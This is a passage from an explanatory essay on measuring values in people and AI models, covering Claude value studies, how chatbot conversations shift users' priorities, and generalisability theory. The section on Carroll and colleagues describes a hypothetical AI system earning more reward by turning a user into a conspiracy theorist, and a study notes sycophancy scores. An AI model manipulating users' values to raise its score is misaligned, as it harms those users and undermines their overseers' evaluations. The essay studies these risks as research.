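Test situations may not resemble what people actually ask. In *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) took 700,000 conversations that people had with Anthropic's Claude models during one week in February 2025 and kept the 308,210 in which the answers required judgement. A Claude model then listed the values in each answer, defined as any considerations about what is good or right that seemed to guide the answer, and found 3,307 in total. Helpfulness appeared in 23.4% of the conversations, but many values, such as "filial piety", were rare.

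Many values were tied to particular tasks. "Healthy boundaries" came up disproportionately in relationship advice, and "historical accuracy" in discussions of controversial events. The frequency of transparency varied least from task to task, but even its standard deviation was 1.23 times its mean.

Some of this variation comes from narrow labels. "Historical accuracy" is unlikely to come up in a conversation about a difficult flatmate. Someone who is honest about both history and a friend's poetry may be acting on one value in both cases, but the study would give it two labels. Huang, Durmus and colleagues point out that many of the values fit under helpfulness, harmlessness or honesty, the broad aims that guided Claude's training. The study is good evidence that Claude attends to different things in different tasks, but weaker evidence that its general values change.

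Anthropic's July 2026 follow-up, *Claude's values across models and languages*, analysed 309,815 conversations with three newer models in 20 languages. The researchers grouped the models' values into 339 broader ones and looked for those that tended to occur together, after adjusting for the task, the topic and the user's own values. On one of the resulting axes, which ran from deference to caution, Opus 4.7 averaged 0.24 standard deviations towards caution and Sonnet 4.6 averaged 0.14 towards deference.

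If conversations follow a bell curve on this axis, a random conversation with Opus 4.7 is more cautious than a random one with Sonnet 4.6 about 61% of the time. Differences between the three models' averages account for only about 3% of the variation on the axis. A model's average therefore only weakly predicts how cautious it will be in any one conversation, even after the adjustments.

Claude also expressed more warmth in Hindi and Arabic and more rigour in English and Russian, so two people using different languages could get different impressions of the same business plan. But some of this variation may come from the labelling. According to The Decoder's *Claude responds with more warmth in Hindi and more rigor in Russian*, Sonnet 4.6 labelled the conversations, including its own, and the researchers could not rule out bias between languages.

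Neither study compared these values with Claude's answers to a questionnaire, so neither shows whether its stated values match its actions. A developer with such data could give each model a questionnaire about deference and caution, then check whether the models rank in the same order on it as they do in their conversations.

### Bad instruments or different situations?

A weak relation between stated values and choices could mean that the instrument is bad or that a value works differently in different situations. There is some evidence for both.

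The kebab example and the unlabelled free answers are clearly failures of measurement. People's choices are also noisy, so no questionnaire could predict them perfectly. When Huang, Qin and colleagues repeated some questions in the same session with the options in a different order, participants gave the same answer only 69.4% of the time.

Howes and Gifford (2009), in *Stable or Dynamic Value Importance?*, sent 276 residents a questionnaire about a realistic conflict of values over an environmental issue. The residents judged the same value to be more or less important depending on the situation. Since their stated values changed, the variation can't be explained only by people failing to act on their values.

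A researcher could separate the two explanations by having the same people choose in several situations, and then choose again in the same situations a month later. Suppose each choice reflects three things: how much the person cares about the value in general, a lasting adjustment that this person makes in this kind of situation, and random error. If these vary independently, with variances *V*, *S* and *E*, the expected correlations between choices are:

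same situation, a month apart: (*V* + *S*) / (*V* + *S* + *E*)

different situations: *V* / (*V* + *S* + *E*)

Suppose choices in different situations correlate at 0.2. If choices in the same situation also correlate at 0.2, then *S* is zero and the weak relation comes from error, so asking more questions and averaging the answers would help. But if choices in the same situation correlate at 0.7, half of all the variation comes from *S*. People would then be treating situations differently in a consistent way, as Anna does with her parents' wishes, and a more precise general score would not help.

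The test has to rule out two other causes of a consistent pattern. If one option is always the most sensible, people will keep choosing it whatever they value, so the researcher should vary the options while keeping the situation the same. A daughter may also always decline to visit her parents because she can't afford the fare. The researcher could ask her how much her parents' wishes matter to her in each situation, as well as what she would do, which would help distinguish a lack of money from a change in her values.

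Testing a model this way requires new situations, because at temperature zero it will usually repeat its earlier answer to the same question. If GLM-4.7 put security ahead of personal growth in twenty different divorce cases but not in disputes between colleagues, its choices would differ consistently between the two kinds of situation. But if its choices varied as much among the divorce cases as they did between divorces and disputes between colleagues, there would be no reason to think the kind of situation affected them.

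## Does using AI change the values being measured?

Asking people to make the same choices again a month later is a fair test only if nothing has changed their values in the meantime. Someone who spends that month discussing her family with a chatbot may answer differently because of those discussions. A developer who measures users' values to align a chatbot with them would then be measuring values the chatbot had helped to shape.

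How much this matters depends on whether the chatbot changes the user's lasting priorities, which Skimina and colleagues call value traits, or only momentary ones, which they call value states.

### How quickly values change

People's lasting priorities change slowly. *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults* (Smallenbroek and Stanciu, 2024) analysed 11 years of answers from 10,860 people aged 25 to 70. Universalism, which is concern for all people and for nature, changed fastest on average, rising by 0.021 standard deviations a year, or about 0.23 over the 11 years. Conformity, benevolence and self-direction showed no significant average change. *Are values stable throughout adulthood?* (Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues, 2023) found that all values kept changing until about age 40 in two German panels that ran for 18 and 26 years.

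Individuals' answers change more over time than these averages suggest. About half of the variation in the Dutch scores came from people answering differently on different occasions. But steady individual trends explained only 1–2% of all the variation, so most of that half must have been temporary ups and downs or random error.

Smallenbroek and Stanciu also cite earlier studies in which people's scores on values questionnaires correlated at 0.75 on average over six weeks and at 0.56 over one to two years. If nobody's values changed within six weeks, the six-week correlation fell short of 1 only because of measurement error. Correcting for that error, the correlation between people's underlying values over one to two years would be 0.56 / 0.75, or about 0.75. That is fairly stable, but a value profile from two years ago would be out of date for some users.

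Even the COVID-19 pandemic had mixed effects on people's values. *Basic personal values in the midst of the COVID-19 pandemic in Italy* reports no average change over 100 days, but its first measurement came after the outbreak began. *Basic human values during the COVID-19 outbreak* found that people in France valued safety and stability more during the first lockdown. It also cites evidence that values tend to return close to their earlier levels after an upheaval.

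A society's average values can also change because younger generations replace older ones. *Individual and generational value change in an adult population* points out that a single survey can't separate this effect from ageing. Researchers can disagree even when they have a long panel, which surveys the same people repeatedly. That paper attributes differences between Dutch age groups mostly to generation, whereas Smallenbroek and Stanciu, using the same panel, attribute them mostly to age. A developer has to update each user's profile as the user gets older if age is the cause, but surveying new users may be enough if the cause is generation.

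### A chatbot that recommended nothing

In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) tested whether a single conversation can shift people's priorities. They preregistered the experiment, publishing their plan before collecting data. In each of three rounds, 200 US adults read a real dilemma, wrote advice for the person facing it, and completed a 19-item form of the PVQ. The dilemmas set personal interests against obligations to others. In one, a 23-year-old who provides most of the care for a disabled younger sibling has signed a lease two hours away.

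Only the second round involved AI. 150 people discussed the dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, usually for up to ten minutes. The chatbots had instructions to act as a "thinking partner" and not to promote values or recommend anything. The other 50 read a fixed AI-written text that restated the considerations in the dilemma. Each round used different PVQ portraits, so nobody could repeat an earlier answer from memory.

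The main outcome was *personal focus*, meaning how much more weight people gave to openness and self-enhancement (achievement and power) than to conservation and concern for others. Rahman and colleagues found that personal focus had risen since the first round by 0.43 points more in the ChatGPT group than in the control group, 0.38 more in the Claude group and 0.31 more in the Gemini group. These differences, on a scale based on six-point ratings, equal 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations. If the groups were otherwise alike, a random person from a chatbot group would score higher than a random person from the control group 60–64% of the time.

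By the third round, the differences had shrunk to between −0.06 and +0.08, and none was statistically significant. Most of the temporary shift came from higher ratings of self-enhancement. People's raw ratings of concern for others hardly fell, but they looked lower after the usual step of subtracting each person's overall average.

At the rate of change measured in the Dutch panel, universalism would take roughly 18 to 24 years to move as far as personal focus did in one conversation. The comparison is rough because the instruments differ. Still, people's lasting priorities are unlikely to have changed that much and changed back within a session of about half an hour, so the conversations probably changed their value states instead.

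A short-lived shift can have lasting results if someone makes a decision before it fades. The daughter with a job offer abroad might accept it right after a chat that brought her career to mind. The shift also matters for systems that infer values from conversations, as Yun and colleagues did, because the conversation may bring out the priorities that the system then records. Rahman and colleagues suggest measuring values before the conversation or after a delay.

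The experiment leaves a good deal open:

- The participants were all American and were advising strangers, so the effect might be larger or smaller for people with their own problems or in other countries.
- The PVQ records what people report about themselves. The researchers did not score which side people's advice favoured, so we don't know whether the shift changed their recommendations.
- The chatbot groups spent about four minutes longer on the second round, and the extra thinking could explain some of the shift. No group talked to a person, so a conversation with a friend might have the same effect.
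- The third round came straight after the second and used a new dilemma. The shift may have faded with time, or the new dilemma may have displaced it.

Rahman and colleagues found no detectable convergence in the direction of people's value profiles or in their advice. People can all move the same way without becoming more alike. But the study could reliably detect only a fairly large narrowing, of about 23 degrees on Schwartz's circle. However, by the third round, people in the chatbot groups differed less from one another than people in the control group did in how strongly they ranked some values above others.

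Shifts may last longer when a chatbot tries to persuade. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), 53 young adults in Hong Kong rated immoral acts on a nine-point scale and then discussed some of them with a chatbot. The chatbot had instructions to lower ratings above five and raise ratings below five. Among the 47 people who returned two weeks later, ratings that the chatbot had tried to lower had fallen from 7.5 to 6.8 on average. Ratings of acts that people had not discussed in moral terms did not change significantly.

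One weakness of this design is that high ratings tend to fall and low ones tend to rise when people repeat a rating, even if nobody tries to persuade them. The control condition mixed high and low ratings, so these changes could have cancelled out there. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled out this explanation. Another weakness is that the study measured judgments of particular acts, such as a manager promoting a relative. Someone could judge that manager less harshly without caring less about fairness.

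Neither experiment followed people through months of ordinary use, so we don't know whether small shifts add up.

### Looping effects

People may also change because of how others classify them, and the classification may then change because they no longer quite fit it. The philosopher Ian Hacking (2006) calls this a *looping effect* in *Kinds of People*. His example is multiple personality. Around 1970, a few psychiatrists began to diagnose it, and more and more unhappy people showed the symptoms their doctors expected. At first, a patient had two or three personalities. Within a decade the average was 17, and having many personalities had become part of the standard description.

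Hacking stresses that a label can't do this alone. His framework has five elements: the classification, the people it covers, institutions, knowledge about those people (both expert and popular), and the experts who produce that knowledge. For multiple personality, the institutions included clinics and television talk shows.

A value measure could create a loop in which it changes the people it classifies and their new behavior then changes the measure. Suppose an app tells some users that they are "family-first" types, explains what such people are like, and reminds them to phone home. Some start phoning every day and come to think of themselves as family-first. If the company then adds daily calls to its definition of the type, the loop is complete. A rater who compares two answers and never sees a score has little reason to change in this way.

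Hacking's evidence comes mainly from psychiatric and medical labels, and he warns that no two cases are alike, so it is unclear how strongly people's values would change in response to seeing their value profiles. A company could find out by showing a random half of its users their profiles and measuring everyone again six months later. If the users who saw their profiles had moved closer to them than the rest had to theirs, seeing the profiles would have changed the values being measured.

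### Whose values count, those before or those after?

An additional problem arises when a system gets a higher score for changing the values it is scored on. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) model this in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* by extending the Markov decision process, a standard model in which a system takes actions step by step and collects rewards. In their version, an action can change the person as well as the world, and the person's state determines how they evaluate every action. That state includes beliefs and moods as well as values, so the model also covers short-lived shifts.

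In the paper's main example, a system can either leave Bob alone or show him conspiracy theories, which would turn him into a conspiracy theorist. At first, Bob rates being left alone at +10 and being shown the theories at −100. Once he believes them, he rates being left alone at −100 and being shown more at +100.

Suppose the system acts twice. Let *R*₀ be Bob's evaluations at the start, *R*₁ his evaluations after the first action *a*₁, and *R*₂ his evaluations after the second action *a*₂. There are at least three ways to compute the total:

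| Whose values count | Formula | Leave Bob alone twice | Show him theories twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob before | *R*₀(*a*₁) + *R*₀(*a*₂) | 10 + 10 = 20 | −100 − 100 = −200 |
| Bob at each moment | *R*₀(*a*₁) + *R*₁(*a*₂) | 10 + 10 = 20 | −100 + 100 = 0 |
| Bob after | *R*₂(*a*₁) + *R*₂(*a*₂) | 10 + 10 = 20 | 100 + 100 = 200 |

The system should leave Bob alone if it is judged by the values he started with, but convert him if it is judged by the values he ends up with. Judging each step by the values he holds at that moment favours leaving him alone over two steps, but over three steps it favours converting him, by a total of 100 to 30.

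The second and third rows also assume that the two Bobs' rewards are on the same scale. If developers learned each Bob's rewards with the Bradley-Terry formula, which determines only the differences between one Bob's rewards, they could add 100 to all the later Bob's rewards and still predict the same choices. But that would raise the 0 in the table to 100, so the system would convert him after all.

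Carroll and colleagues give another example with exactly the same numbers as Bob's. Diana is tired and scrolling on her sofa, and doesn't want her AI trainer to nudge her to exercise. Once she has exercised, she is glad of the nudges and wants more. Many people would favor the later Diana's preferences, even though it may seem obvious that the earlier Bob's should count. A formula that uses only those numbers must treat the two cases the same way, so it can't match both judgments. It would help to ask Bob and Diana what they think of the change itself, which the model doesn't represent directly.

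Existing methods already involve this choice, usually implicitly. Carroll and colleagues compare RLHF, where raters judge an answer after reading it, to counting the values people hold afterwards. They compare recommender systems that maximise clicks to counting the values people hold at each moment. Learning someone's preferences once and then training on them resembles counting the values they held beforehand. This can keep people from changing. If Bob already believes the theories when the system learns his preferences, the system will act to keep him believing them.

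They examine eight rules and find problems with all of them. Some reward unwanted influence, while others are so cautious that the system may do almost nothing. One of their own proposals, for example, allows only behaviour that every version of the person would consider at least as good as inaction, which for both Bob and Diana leaves only inaction.

*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) adds that an assistant that fits its user's values better will probably earn more trust, and so have more influence over those values. If so, measuring values better could lead AI to change them more. But Rahman and colleagues found that people's trust in the chatbot did not predict how far their priorities shifted in a single conversation. Their sample was too small to rule out a modest effect, and trust may matter more over months.

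### Measuring something that moves

Researchers who want to keep measuring values can reply that values can be measured even if they vary and measuring them changes them. A cold thermometer slightly cools a small cup of tea, but the tea still has a temperature, and one can estimate the change. To do the same for values, researchers need repeated measurements, control groups and a rule for choosing which moment's values to use.

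Researchers could distinguish a brief shift in values from a lasting one by measuring people's values before a conversation, right after it, and again some weeks later. They would need a control group because people's values also change as they age or live through a crisis. Few people would give up chatbots for a year, so researchers could instead randomly assign participants to one of two assistants that handle personal dilemmas differently.

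Such a study would have to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of *d* standard deviations, each group needs about 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*² people. That is 63 people per group for a difference of 0.5, but about 1,570 for a difference of 0.1, the amount universalism changed in five years in the Dutch panel.

Developers could then limit a system's influence. *Constructive Alignment* proposes two caps on how far a person's preferences may shift from how they would have developed under a baseline system, one for each step and one for the cumulative shift. Developers can use a control group to estimate that baseline for the average user, but not for any particular user. They would also have to decide how to count shifts that fade. If every temporary shift counted toward the cumulative cap, a user could reach it and still have the values she started with.

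Choosing which moment's values to count is a moral decision that data can't settle. Papers that treat values as static avoid the question, but a system trained on one fixed set of ratings still favours the values people held when they gave those ratings. One possible rule is to rely most on values that a user expressed before using the assistant and still expresses after a few weeks without it. This would protect Bob, but a woman who realised while talking to a chatbot that she had always obeyed her father out of fear would have to wait before the chatbot gave her new view full weight. Developers should choose the rule before they see the scores, because otherwise they could pick the moment at which their system looks best aligned.

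## Can measurement work if each claim is limited to a context?

A rule about which moment's values to count limits what researchers can conclude from a score. They can narrow their claims further by limiting them to a named population, kind of situation and instrument. For example, "People give their parents' wishes a weight of 3.8 out of 6" would become "400 patients at one Singapore hospital, answering four questions about medical decisions in March 2026, gave their parents' wishes an average weight of 3.8 out of 6". The narrower claim would still hold if the same patients ignored their parents' wishes at work.

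Limiting each claim to a context fits the view of Wallach and colleagues that an instrument is valid only for a particular use. But it helps only if values are reasonably stable within that context, and if a claim narrowed enough to be true still covers enough to be useful.

### Separating people, situations and error

*Generalisability theory*, which the psychologist Lee Cronbach and colleagues introduced in 1963, is a way of calculating how far a score carries over to other conditions. An ordinary reliability coefficient lumps everything that disturbs a score into one error term, whereas generalisability theory divides it by source. If people rate how much their parents' wishes matter in several situations, each rating is the sum of five parts:

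rating = overall average + person + situation + person × situation + error

The person part is someone's general concern for their parents' wishes. The situation part is a shift that everyone shares, for example if people generally give parents less weight at work. The person-by-situation part is one person's lasting adjustment in a particular situation, like Anna's steep drop at work. As with choices, only repeated ratings of the same situation can separate that adjustment from error.

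Suppose the variance is 0.3 for persons, 0.5 for persons by situations and 0.2 for error. If a researcher wants to rank people by how much they care in general, only the first part is signal. With one rating in each of *n* situations, the reliability is:

0.3 / (0.3 + (0.5 + 0.2) / *n*)

For one situation this is 0.30, and for the average of ten it is 0.3 / 0.37, or about 0.81. Two questionnaires that each covered ten different situations would therefore rank people in much the same order. So a general score can be reliable even when half the variation comes from people responding differently to different situations. Test designers know this pattern from practical tests. According to *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), people's scores on these tests depend heavily on which tasks they get, so a dependable score takes many tasks.

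A reliable average can still poorly predict a person's rating in one situation. In the example, the average of ten ratings correlates with a person's rating in an eleventh situation at only 0.3 / √0.37 = 0.49. Of two people picked at random, the one with the higher average will give the higher rating in the new situation about 66% of the time. Averaging over infinitely many situations would raise this only to 68%. One earlier rating of that same situation would correlate with the new rating at 0.8 and order the two people correctly 80% of the time. A hospital that wants to know what patients think about medical decisions should ask about medical decisions.

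Developers who need to know the level of a score, not just its rank, also have to count the shifts that everyone shares. If these shifts have a variance of 0.4, the coefficient for ten situations falls from 0.81 to 0.3 / (0.3 + 1.1 / 10) = 0.73.

The right figure depends on the claim. Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, explains that researchers first have to define the conditions they would accept as interchangeable. If the ten situations are a sample from many similar ones, the reliability is 0.81. If the claim is about only those ten, people's reactions to them count as signal, and the reliability rises to (0.3 + 0.5 / 10) / 0.37 = 0.95. Both figures are correct, but quoting the second to support a claim about family life in general would be misleading.

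Kishore uses simulated data to demonstrate the same point for language models that rate texts. In the simulation, three models rated 120 requests to a professor for more time, using four wordings of the instructions and five runs of each. Each model's ratings under a given wording were consistent across runs (0.91 to 0.94), but they were less reliable (0.74) as a guide to the ratings that other acceptable models and wordings would give. Running the same model and wording five times raised this reliability to 0.78, while four ratings from two models with two wordings raised it to 0.88.

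High generalisability doesn't guarantee validity. Kishore built a shared bias into the simulation that made all the models score longer requests higher than human raters did. This bias made the models' scores look more reliable. If every model used as a rater scored formal language as respect towards parents, adding more models would not reveal the error.

Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, applied generalisability theory to real safety scores from six models on four benchmarks. Gringras tested the models both directly and inside three *scaffolds*, which are software that wraps a model and may split its task into steps. A single overall safety score had a reliability of 0.25, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.88, which is too wide to show whether the score is useless or very good. Gringras concludes that developers should test each configuration separately and not base release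 decisions on one combined number.

### Stable patterns across situations

If Anna and Ben weigh their parents' wishes differently at home than at work, and that difference lasts, a researcher can measure it as a fact about them. The PVQ would miss it because its portraits name no context. *Revisiting the Trans-situationality of Values in Schwartz's Portrait Values Questionnaire* notes that researchers usually assume a person's priorities are the same at work, at school and at home, although some cross-cultural research casts doubt on this.

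The best-known evidence for such patterns comes from personality psychology. *A Cognitive-Affective System Theory of Personality* (Mischel and Shoda, 1995) describes a study of children aged 7 to 13 at a summer camp. Over six weeks, observers watched each child for an average of 167 hours and recorded their behavior in five situations: when another child teased or threatened them, when another child approached them in a friendly way, and when an adult praised them, warned them or gave them a time-out.

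The researchers compared each child with the other children in the same situation, which removed the shifts they all shared. They then divided each child's episodes into two samples and checked whether the pattern was the same in both. One child was far more verbally aggressive than the others when warned by an adult, but less aggressive than average when another child was friendly. Another child was most aggressive when other children were friendly. Mischel and Shoda call these *if-then* patterns.

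If the differences between situations had been random, the average correlation between the two samples would have been about zero. It was 0.47 for verbal aggression, 0.41 for compliance, 0.28 for whining and 0.19 for friendly or helpful talk. This correlation is roughly the person-by-situation variance divided by the sum of that variance and the remaining error variance. So about half of the variation in the children's patterns of verbal aggression was lasting, but only about a fifth for friendly or helpful talk, and the rest was noise even with 167 hours of observation.

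Mischel and Shoda compare averages to climate. Knowing that San Francisco is generally cooler than Los Angeles is useful, but someone deciding what to wear tomorrow needs a forecast. They also report that students who considered themselves consistently conscientious did not behave more consistently across situations than other students, but their if-then patterns were much more stable, with correlations near 0.5 compared with near zero for the others. A woman who says she has always respected her parents may likewise be describing a stable pattern, even if she respects them in some matters and overrules them in others.

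These studies concern behaviour, and a child who lashes out when teased may not think that lashing out is important or good. Howes and Gifford found that ratings of a value's importance change with the situation, but this doesn't show that each person's pattern of ratings is stable over time. Showing that would require the same people to rate the same situations more than once.

Skimina and colleagues show how researchers could collect such data. Seven times a day for a week, they asked 374 Polish participants what they had just been doing and how important each of nine values had been to them while doing it. Pleasure was the value people most often rated as very important when watching television, and personal safety when travelling by car, bus, train or plane. The study pooled these reports across people, so its results describe situations more than individuals. A longer study could check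 whether some people worry about safety on every train journey while others never do.

### Instruments built for particular contexts

Some alignment researchers have begun to build context into their surveys. In *ValueCompass*, Shen, Knearem and colleagues (2025) adapted Schwartz's questionnaires to four uses of AI: writing, education, health care and public services. They surveyed 112 people in seven countries about 56 values and put the same questions to five language models. The 28 contexts were the combinations of country and use. They then scored how well each model matched people in each country. DeepSeek-R1 had the best average score, 0.53 on a scale from 0 to 1, but it scored 0.69 for Germany and 0.26 for India.

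Reporting the countries separately is better than reporting only the average, but the data are too limited to support many claims about a context. Each context had just four respondents. If ratings within a context have a variance of 2, as in the earlier example of countries A and B, the standard error of the difference between two contexts is √(2/4 + 2/4) = 1 point, so a real difference of one point would be hard to distinguish from chance. Each person also answered only once, about one use of AI, so the study can't separate differences between situations from differences between people, and it can't detect if-then patterns.

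The matching score can also be low when people and a model agree on most values. Shen and colleagues code agreement with a value as 0 and disagreement as 1, then compute an F1 score, which normally ignores values that both sides accept. Suppose people and a model both accept 47 of the 56 values and both reject 3, while each side rejects 3 that the other accepts. They match on 50 values, or 89%, but the F1 score is (2 × 3) / (2 × 3 + 3 + 3) = 0.5. If Indian respondents rejected very few values, this could partly explain the models' low scores for India. Publishing the percentage of matches as well would help readers interpret the result.

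Chetvergov and colleagues treat the instrument itself as part of the context. In STONIC, they tie every result to the prompt, the response format, the order of the options, the scoring model and the collection of situations. They merge scores from ratings, choices and free answers only if tests on the same situations show that the scores agree. The main conditions are:

- At least 80% of the data in each of the four collections must be usable, and they must cover at least 80 situations.
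- The effect must pass a significance test that allows for the number of tests.
- It must point the same way in at least three collections, and must not reverse when the researchers leave out any one of them.

If a comparison fails, they report only the narrower result. For example, they may report that a model's ratings predicted its choices without claiming that its free answers express the same values. They also don't count missing data as evidence of no effect. Under this approach, none of the models they tested gets a single value profile.

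The 80% threshold is a convention, and a model with 79% usable data is hardly different from one with 81%. But choosing the threshold in advance prevents researchers from merging formats only when they like the result. The rule doesn't make the situations representative, and Chetvergov and colleagues say that their collections don't cover all cultures, languages or uses of AI.

A narrow claim also needs evidence that the instrument measures the value in question. *The Proxy Presumption* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) sets out a procedure for this. The procedure is meant for measures that turn text into numbers and score ideas such as creativity by the distances between those numbers, but most of it applies to values. Researchers first define the concept and list what might be mistaken for it, such as topic, style or length. They collect clear examples, clear non-examples and borderline cases,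 and ask independent experts whether the scores look right. They then design the instrument to reduce the influence of the listed factors, and run up to five checks.

For a hospital that scores chatbot replies on respect for parents, the checks might be:

1. *Stability*: do the scores survive small changes, such as a reworded instruction to the scoring model?
2. *Agreement with another measure*: do they match ratings by nurses who know the patients' families?
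3. *Distinctness*: do they add anything to what the length, politeness and topic of a reply already predict?
4. *Known groups*: do they separate replies that experts consider clearly respectful from clearly disrespectful ones?
5. *Prediction*: do they forecast something that matters, such as complaints from families?

Li and colleagues checked the stability and distinctness of a measure of gratitude in short texts. Scores from eight versions of the measure agreed well, with a coefficient of 0.85 out of a maximum of 1. But the topic of a text alone explained 78% of the variation in the scores. Li and colleagues regard this as a warning sign, though it is hard to interpret for gratitude because the word "thanks" is both a clue to the topic and the most obvious evidence of gratitude. Respect for parents would raise the same difficulty, since most replies that express it will mention parents.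 A researcher could compare replies that all discuss parents but differ in how much respect they show.

Researchers often run only the easier checks on their measures. Li and colleagues examined 17 influential papers that measure social concepts in text. Eleven gave strong evidence that their scores were stable, but none fully ruled out that its scores reflected something other than the intended concept.

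### When contexts multiply

ValueCompass has 28 contexts. Dividing each by three age groups, and by whether users want advice for themselves or for someone else, would make 168, and surveying 100 people in each would take 16,800 respondents. Critics can always name another distinction that might matter, so there is no natural point to stop adding contexts.

This objection is weak against claims about averages, because a researcher can sample situations as a pollster samples voters. With the variances in the example, 21 situations are enough for a reliability of 0.9, even if there are millions to choose from. The objection is much stronger against a developer who wants a separate score for every context. A pilot study can show which distinctions make little difference, but it is risky to drop a distinction because its overall effect is small. In Gringras's study, the choice of scaffold explained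 only 0.5% of the variation in results. Yet on a test of *sycophancy*, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, one scaffold lowered Claude Opus 4.6's safety score by 16.8 percentage points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8.

Someone also has to decide which situations count as alike. Mischel and Shoda warn against grouping them by place, because both teasing and praise can happen on the same playground. They found their five situations by asking children and staff to describe other children and noting the circumstances that came up, such as "when someone teases him about his glasses". Researchers can then use data to compare groupings. If Anna's ratings are similar across decisions about illness but not across family matters in general, "illness" is the more useful category for her.

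However, the best grouping may differ between people and cultures. One person employed by her father may treat his instructions about invoices as a work matter, while another in the same position may treat them as a family matter. If most people in one country think like the first and most in another like the second, an average for "work" will not mean the same thing in both. Researchers therefore have to justify and test their categories in each group they compare, which makes the work harder but doesn't make the categories arbitrary.

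A general-purpose assistant will also be used in situations that nobody sampled, and the objection is strongest there. If a new situation resembles those in the sample, a researcher can at least estimate how uncertain a prediction will be. In the example, the prediction for Anna would have a standard deviation of √0.5, or about 0.71 points, even if the researcher knew her general score and the typical reaction to the new situation exactly. If the situation is of an entirely new kind, like the offer of a chatbot that imitates a dead father, the sample provides no basis for that estimate.

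Rare cases add up when many people use a system. Suppose a developer checks 1,000 randomly chosen conversations and finds none about imitating the dead. At 95% confidence, the true share could still be as high as about 0.3%, which would be about 30,000 out of ten million conversations a day. A hospital can restrict its assistant to the kinds of question it has tested, but the developer of a general-purpose assistant also has to choose how it should respond to kinds it hasn't tested.

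## Can values be written down in a form that carries over to new situations?

Some researchers argue that values can be measured, but that alignment research records them in the wrong form. For example, a developer may have to decide what a chatbot should tell a woman who is thinking of having her dead father imitated. A score for how much patients weigh their parents' wishes doesn't help with that decision, but a description of what people pay attention to when they honour a parent might.

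Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, compare three forms. *Preference data* rank options without giving reasons. *Values as text* are principles in ordinary language, which a language model has to interpret. *Thick models of value*, which they favour, come with rules about what counts as a value and how values relate to one another. They compare these rules to a grammar, which limits how people build sentences but not what they say. For the daughter with a job offer abroad, the three might look like this:

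| Form | What a developer might record | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Preference data | Raters preferred the reply that mentions her mother | Why they preferred it |
| Values as text | "Respect users' family ties" | What respect requires here |
| Thick model | When a decision affects a parent, look for chances to consult her before it is final | Whether this is that kind of decision |

They object to text mainly because it gives no reliable basis for reasoning. Suppose a student asks a model instructed to be helpful for the answers to a take-home exam. Giving the answers helps the student pass, refusing helps the student learn, and explaining the concepts does some of both. The word "helpful" doesn't settle which is right, so the model may choose differently next time. Values written as text can also be slogans. "Family values" might stand for a considered view about raising children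 or only for loyalty to a party.

A thick model can restrict what counts as a value. It can exclude anything people want only as a means, such as wealth. It can require that people use the value to justify what they do, or that the value proves useful from many points of view, as honesty does. It can also require a new value to improve on an old one, for example by correcting an omission. Edelman and colleagues concede that thick models are "still mostly theoretical", with few implementations. Their most developed example is the *moral graph*, which three of them had built earlier.

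### From an interview to a values card

*What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) starts from the philosopher Charles Taylor's idea that values are criteria people use in choosing and care about as more than a means to something else. Someone picking a restaurant to reconnect with an old friend wants it to be open and intimate enough for a real conversation. Only intimacy is a value by this definition, because it reflects something she cherishes.

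To find such criteria, a chatbot running on GPT-4 interviewed each participant about how ChatGPT should answer a difficult question. Participants chose one of three cases: a Christian girl considering an abortion, a parent whose ten-year-old won't do his homework, or someone asking what weapons the January 6th rioters used. If a participant replied with a slogan or a rule, the chatbot could ask what good the rule protects, when the participant had lived by it, or what someone they admire would pay attention to in the same position.

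The interviewer then wrote a *values card* with a title, a short summary and a list of things to pay attention to. Participants could ask for changes. If GPT-4 judged that a card matched an existing one, the participant saw the existing card instead and said how well it fitted.

The format can separate meanings that a questionnaire would merge. Klingefjord and colleagues show three cards that might all be called honesty. One directs attention to the strength of the evidence for a claim, another to how the listener could misunderstand it, and the third to whether the speaker's words match her authentic self. A woman who honours her parents by obeying them and one who honours them by arguing with them openly would also get different cards, though both might choose 5 on a rating scale.

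### From cards to a moral graph

Next, Klingefjord and colleagues had to decide which card a model should follow when several apply. They call one value *wiser* than another in a given context if someone who has learned to choose by the first no longer needs the second in that context. The first might clarify what mattered about the second, or balance it against something else.

GPT-4 picked pairs of cards and, for each pair, wrote a story about a person who moved from one value to the other. Each participant read three stories and said whether the person in each had become wiser, answering yes, no or not sure. If a majority said yes, the pair became an arrow in the graph, labelled with its context.

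One arrow runs from "Inspiring Discipline" to "Igniting Curiosity" in the context "when motivation is an issue". The discipline card lists inspiring examples, role models, strategies for instilling discipline and the sense of achievement that follows as things to attend to. The curiosity card lists moments when the user's eyes light up, signs of genuine curiosity, and chances to guide the user towards a passion. In the accompanying story, the narrator used to rely on routines and felt exhausted. After a chat with a friend about astronomy led to hours of happy research, the narrator concluded that curiosity is a more enjoyable way to achieve things than discipline. Participants did not rank curiosity against fostering a healthy family environment, because moving from one to the other means caring about something different.

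Klingefjord and colleagues used PageRank, Google's method for ranking web pages, to find the best value for a context. Suppose people judge value A wiser than B, and D wiser than A, so that B links to A and A links to D. In a plain count, A and D have one vote each. With PageRank's usual settings, each value gets 0.15 plus 85% of the score of any value that links only to it. B scores 0.15, A scores 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.15 = 0.28, and D scores 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.28 = 0.39. D ranks highest because it improves on a value that was itself an improvement. This assumes that if D is wiser than A and A is wiser than B, then D is wiser than B, an assumption that Klingefjord and colleagues say needs more research.

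The 500 participants were representative of the United States by age, sex and political affiliation, and typically took 15 minutes. They produced 85 distinct values and 100 arrows. Of the participants, 97% arrived at a card, 89.1% felt well represented, and 89% thought their value had ended up in a fair position. On every question about legitimacy that Klingefjord and colleagues compared, the process scored higher than a website where people vote on one another's statements.

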